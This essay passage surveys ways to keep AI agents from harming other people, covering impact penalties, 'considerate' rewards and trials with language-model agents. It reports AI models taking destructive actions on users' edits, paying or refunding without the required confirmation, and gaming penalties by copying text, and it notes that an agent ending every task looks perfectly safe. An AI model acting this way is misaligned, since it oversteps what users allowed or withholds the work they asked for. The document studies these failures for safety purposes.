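People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must arise because people often reject a plan in order to improve it. Still, the difference suggests that an agent should show its requester the campaign's purpose, the recipient list and a sample message before it drafts 300 emails. The requester could then reject the whole campaign with one decision.

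An operator can also reserve human attention for work that affects other people. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer lets the automatic check handle all of his own coding work, but he checks each review himself when the agent reviews other people's code.

### Penalties for changing the world

Limits and approvals restrict what an agent can do without changing what it has learned to pursue. Researchers have also tried to train agents to avoid side effects, mostly in simple simulated worlds. A common example is a robot that breaks a vase while taking the shortest route across a room, because its reward depends on reaching the destination and not on keeping the vase intact.

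Krakovna and colleagues proposed one solution in 2019, which is to subtract a penalty based on relative reachability. After each action, the method compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss in how easily the robot can reach other states. Breaking the vase raises the penalty because the robot can never again reach any state with an intact vase.

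Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, measures goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the agent's new reward for taking action *a* in state *s* as

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / scale(*s*).

Here *R* is the original reward, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The action *a*₀ is a baseline such as doing nothing, and dividing by the scale makes the penalties comparable across states. The penalty is large when an action greatly changes what the agent could achieve, for better or worse. Overman and Bayati note that the designer has to calculate every *Q*ᵢ, has no principled way to choose *λ*, and gets no guarantee about how often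 the agent will still do harm.

A more basic problem with unwanted email is that both methods measure what the agent itself can still do. After sending 300 emails, it can do almost everything it could before, so its penalty would be close to zero unless one of the extra goals happened to depend on the recipients' time.

### Counting other people's prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, change whose prospects count. They quote an earlier observation by Amodei and colleagues: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." In their method, the agent receives its ordinary reward while it works. When it finishes in some final state *s*′, it also receives

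*γ* · *α*₂ · Σ *P*(*V*) · *V*(*s*′).

Each *V* is a guess at how well other people or agents can do from that state onward, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that the guess is right. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The "caring coefficient" *α*₂ sets how much others' prospects count, and *α*₁ sets how much the agent's own reward counts.

They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, two agents each have to build a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. An agent loses 1 point for every step, and the second agent loses 100 if it can't finish because the first has left with the key. In this version both agents work at the same time, so the first agent's reward includes a share of the second agent's reward throughout.

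| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits while the second agent uses the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, and the second avoids losing 90, so a coefficient just over 1/90 is enough for the first agent to return it. If the coefficient is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

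Too much concern for one person can also hurt another. In a second example, the shortest path to an exit crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob, who would have taken the short path, has to go the long way too.

The same calculation applies to the company's mailing. If the agent's reward is the company's $57 minus *α* times the recipients' $150, sending all 300 emails is worse than sending none whenever *α* is above 0.38.

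Alamdari and colleagues don't try to solve the hard part, which is how an agent would learn realistic values for other people and compare gains and losses between people who measure them on different scales. Their method can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others arrives only at the end. They prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, including that every step carries a negative reward.

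Another version of the reward counts losses to others but gives no credit for improvements. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a shared kitchen, which should leave some milk if others may need it later. The paper also describes rewarding the agent for leaving other people able to start their own tasks.

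All these methods allow a large enough gain to outweigh the harm. If each welcome email were worth $60 to the company, the mailing's total would be positive even though 297 people still lost a minute each. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead has the agent first rule out actions whose effect on the recipient is unacceptable, then use the remaining actions to pursue its own goal. This protects individual recipients better, but a strict version would also rule out nearly all contact with strangers.

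### Trials with language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have tried related ideas on language models, though nobody appears to have trained an office agent on the time recipients spend on its messages. The closest example from a major developer concerns other people's edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's changes. During training, the company therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

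OpenAI's later models did not improve steadily. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. It then reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Many things changed between these models, so the results don't show what any one training method achieved.

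Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, studied training methods more directly. They labelled each tool by its effect and put sending email in the same class as deleting data. The agent had to propose any action in that class and wait for the user to confirm it. They trained small models on examples of good behaviour, then added training against bad actions. The extra training did not improve success on new tasks, and in several cases reduced it.

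Training the model to ask for confirmation carried over poorly to new tools. On 547 shopping tasks with tools that had not appeared in training, the original 4-billion-parameter model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times. After training on good examples, it did so 24 times. In some purchases, the model paid again when the user objected to the wording of its answer. Adding effect labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names in training reduced the number only to 19. One method that trained on pairs of good and bad actions reduced it to 5, but the model also completed far fewer tasks. Larger models may generalise better, but operators should retest whether an agent asks for confirmation whenever it gets a new tool.

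Penalties can also make a model useless. *RLNVR* (2025) penalised a language model for several faults at once, including repetition, empty answers and copying its prompt. The combined penalties outweighed the rewards, and the model still learned that copying familiar text was the safest choice. The developers had to cut the penalties by 60–75%.

A test of harm alone would miss this problem. *SafeAgent* (2025) notes that an agent that ends every task immediately scores 100% on safety. Its developers therefore also had people check whether their safety-trained agents still did what users asked. The agents did so in 72–100% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and more often than before the training. An equivalent test for an email agent would include some messages that recipients clearly need, such as a warning that their order will be late, and check that the agent still sends them.

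Overman and Bayati apply a penalty when the agent chooses an action, without training it further. Several weaker models score each possible action, and the penalty grows as those scores differ more from the scores for a cautious baseline. The system raises the penalty after a harmful choice and lowers it after safe ones. In text-based games, this reduced ethical violations while keeping much of the reward. But the method depends on someone reporting the harm, so the system would not raise the penalty if recipients deleted an email without complaining.

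*HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much an agent will give up to protect others by showing a model an animal in its path and the price of avoiding it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. An operator could test an email agent similarly by offering it a less intrusive way to do a task, such as sending one message to a shared inbox instead of 40 personal ones, and raising the cost of that option until the agent stops choosing it.
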